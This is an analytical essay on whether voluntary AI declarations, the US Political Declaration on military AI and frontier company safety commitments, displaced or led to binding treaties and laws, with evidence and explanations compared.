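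Overall support for a treaty has grown. At the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research counted 46 states that backed negotiations based on the experts' text. By September 2026 it counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. It also counted 130 states that had expressed support for a binding instrument in general, so at least 54 had done so without backing that text.

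In March 2026, 26 countries backed negotiations for the first time, when the African Group made a joint statement. Few African states had endorsed the Declaration. If support had grown because Washington had stopped promoting the Declaration by then, many of the new supporters should have been former endorsers. Someone who believes in displacement could still argue that support would have grown faster without the Declaration.

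### Did officials use the Declaration as an excuse?

When Breaking Defense asked the State Department in 2023 about the Latin American and Caribbean call for a treaty, officials did not claim that the Declaration made one unnecessary. They said it was "not the right time" for a treaty, citing disagreements among states, and described the Declaration as "complementary to, but independent of" the CCW talks. In the same answer, they promoted the Declaration as a foundation for a wider discussion.

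Wareham was not persuaded. In a post that Gizmodo reproduced, she wrote that the United States was pitching the Declaration as an interim step after opposing new law for a decade.

People who did not oppose the Declaration provide better evidence that it competes with a treaty. CNAS, which supported the Declaration, wrote that it offered a positive American vision "in the face of numerous calls for an international regime". According to the note in the *American Journal of International Law*, the non-binding approach "implies that existing international law regulates AI adequately". If so, a government can use this approach to suggest that enough is being done without saying so.

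Britain also used the slow treaty talks in the CCW as a reason not to act, and did not need the Declaration to do so. In October 2024, according to Article 36, a defence minister answered a question about a treaty by citing the CCW experts' mandate. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36 thinks the statement was meant to prevent discussion elsewhere. When 42 states then asked to start negotiations in the CCW, Britain did not join them.

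American opposition to a treaty also looks much the same before the 2023 Declaration, while the United States was promoting it, and after that promotion stopped. Løvold blames the CCW's consensus rule for the lack of a treaty. The Declaration may still have helped hesitant allies by giving them something to endorse. Showing this would require internal records, such as a briefing that advised a minister to mention the Declaration when asked about a treaty.

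The voluntary frontier AI commitments may have weakened the laws that followed without preventing them. California's law left out the outside audits that some legislators had wanted. A law that copies existing practice is easier to pass, but companies can argue that anything stricter is unreasonable. The voluntary frameworks could therefore have helped the law pass sooner while limiting what it contains. Company lobbying could have produced the same result, so the missing audits do not prove that the frameworks were the cause.

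### Why company promises went further

Whether companies or states made the promises partly explains the difference between the tracks. Governments have not turned their own summit promises into law on the frontier track either. At Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks and, in the same week, ministers planned risk thresholds for the same technology. Only the frameworks became a legal duty, in California, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference.

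Jurisdiction is the most convincing explanation. A legislature can order a company to publish a document and fine it for refusing, but a government that regulates its own army writes the rule, enforces it and can waive it. The exemptions in the frontier laws support this explanation, because many military uses of a model fall outside the law even though its developer and safety framework may be the same for every buyer.

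A law requiring a defence ministry to publish its tests and answer to an outside regulator would count against the jurisdiction explanation, but no such law is known to have come from the declarations. The explanation is limited, however, because a government with jurisdiction over a company may still choose not to regulate it. Britain has jurisdiction over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but has no dedicated law on frontier models.

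Precision helps to explain which company promises became law. It is easier to write a statute that requires publishing a framework than one that requires "appropriate care". The explanation would be weaker if legislators regularly adopted vague duties and ignored specific ones, and there is at least one example of each. The EU's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is about as open to interpretation as the Declaration's measure on testing. The Pathways to Action recommend quite specific steps, such as audit trails, but no law is known to have followed from them.

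The frontier promises were also easier to check, but governments sometimes regulate conduct they cannot observe. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without an inspection system. Legislators can also require an organisation under their authority to reveal secret conduct to a regulator. The EU, for example, gave its AI Office the power to demand documents that companies had kept private.

The military declarations also competed with the CCW talks. Governments that wanted binding rules could concentrate on those talks, while their opponents had a reason to keep the declarations weak. No similar talks on a global treaty for dangerous models competed with the frontier summits. The closest UN equivalent is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as a place to compare and contest different approaches. But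 competition with the CCW talks does not easily explain the lack of binding rules on intelligence software and targeting aids, which the Political Declaration covers but which lie outside those talks.

Rivalry between great powers explains the lack of treaties better than it explains the difference between the two tracks. Armies do not want to give up an advantage, and one objecting state can block a CCW text. But Klare reported that the United States and Russia, though rivals, both voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI. Rivalry is also strong among frontier developers, who cite it when they loosen their promises, yet the EU and California regulated them. A domestic law does not need a rival government's consent, so rivalry is a smaller obstacle to it than to a treaty.

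We cannot measure how much each explanation contributed from only two tracks, especially since the explanations reinforce one another. For instance, promises that legislators can enforce are often also more precise. A useful test would be a country whose parliament regulates its army's AI as closely as it regulates AI companies. If outside inspection still failed there, secrecy would look more important than jurisdiction.

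### Changing practice without changing the law

Declarations might also change what people do in ministries and companies, even if no law follows. Steene and Jenks take this view of the Declaration. RSIS similarly wants any future REAIM summit to focus on practical safeguards instead of another outcome document.

The United States is a poor test of this effect because in 2023 the State Department could already cite published policies implementing the measures. A ministry that started without a policy, perhaps Malawi's, would be a better one.

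An order that cited the Declaration would be weaker evidence than training records, a contract that gave the ministry's auditors access to a supplier's data, or a system that officials rejected after a review. A researcher could then compare Malawi with a similar country that did not endorse the Declaration. If both countries' ministries adopted the same rules at the same time because a supplier or ally had provided a template, the Declaration probably made little difference.

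Researchers could also ask the working-group officials who saw the Pentagon's toolkit in March 2024 whether they used any of it at home, and check their ministries' guidance for passages copied from it. Some of this evidence would be available even if the AI systems were secret. There is currently no public evidence that a ministry changed its practice because of the Declaration.

There is more evidence about companies. The nine signatories that added a framework by the end of 2025 are a better test than the three that already had one at Seoul, because the summit's deadline probably influenced some of the nine. A change in conduct would show up as earlier testing, more safety staff, or a release delayed because a model had crossed a threshold. Internal emails and test dates could show whether the framework caused the delay or the company would have waited anyway.

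Evidence that a practice survived when it became expensive would be especially valuable. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, which suggests that competition can override a voluntary commitment even after a company has built procedures around it. But a company that drops its promise may keep its testing team and continue using the results to improve its safeguards. To find out how much of the practice remains, researchers would have to compare what a company tested, and when, before and after it changed its promise.
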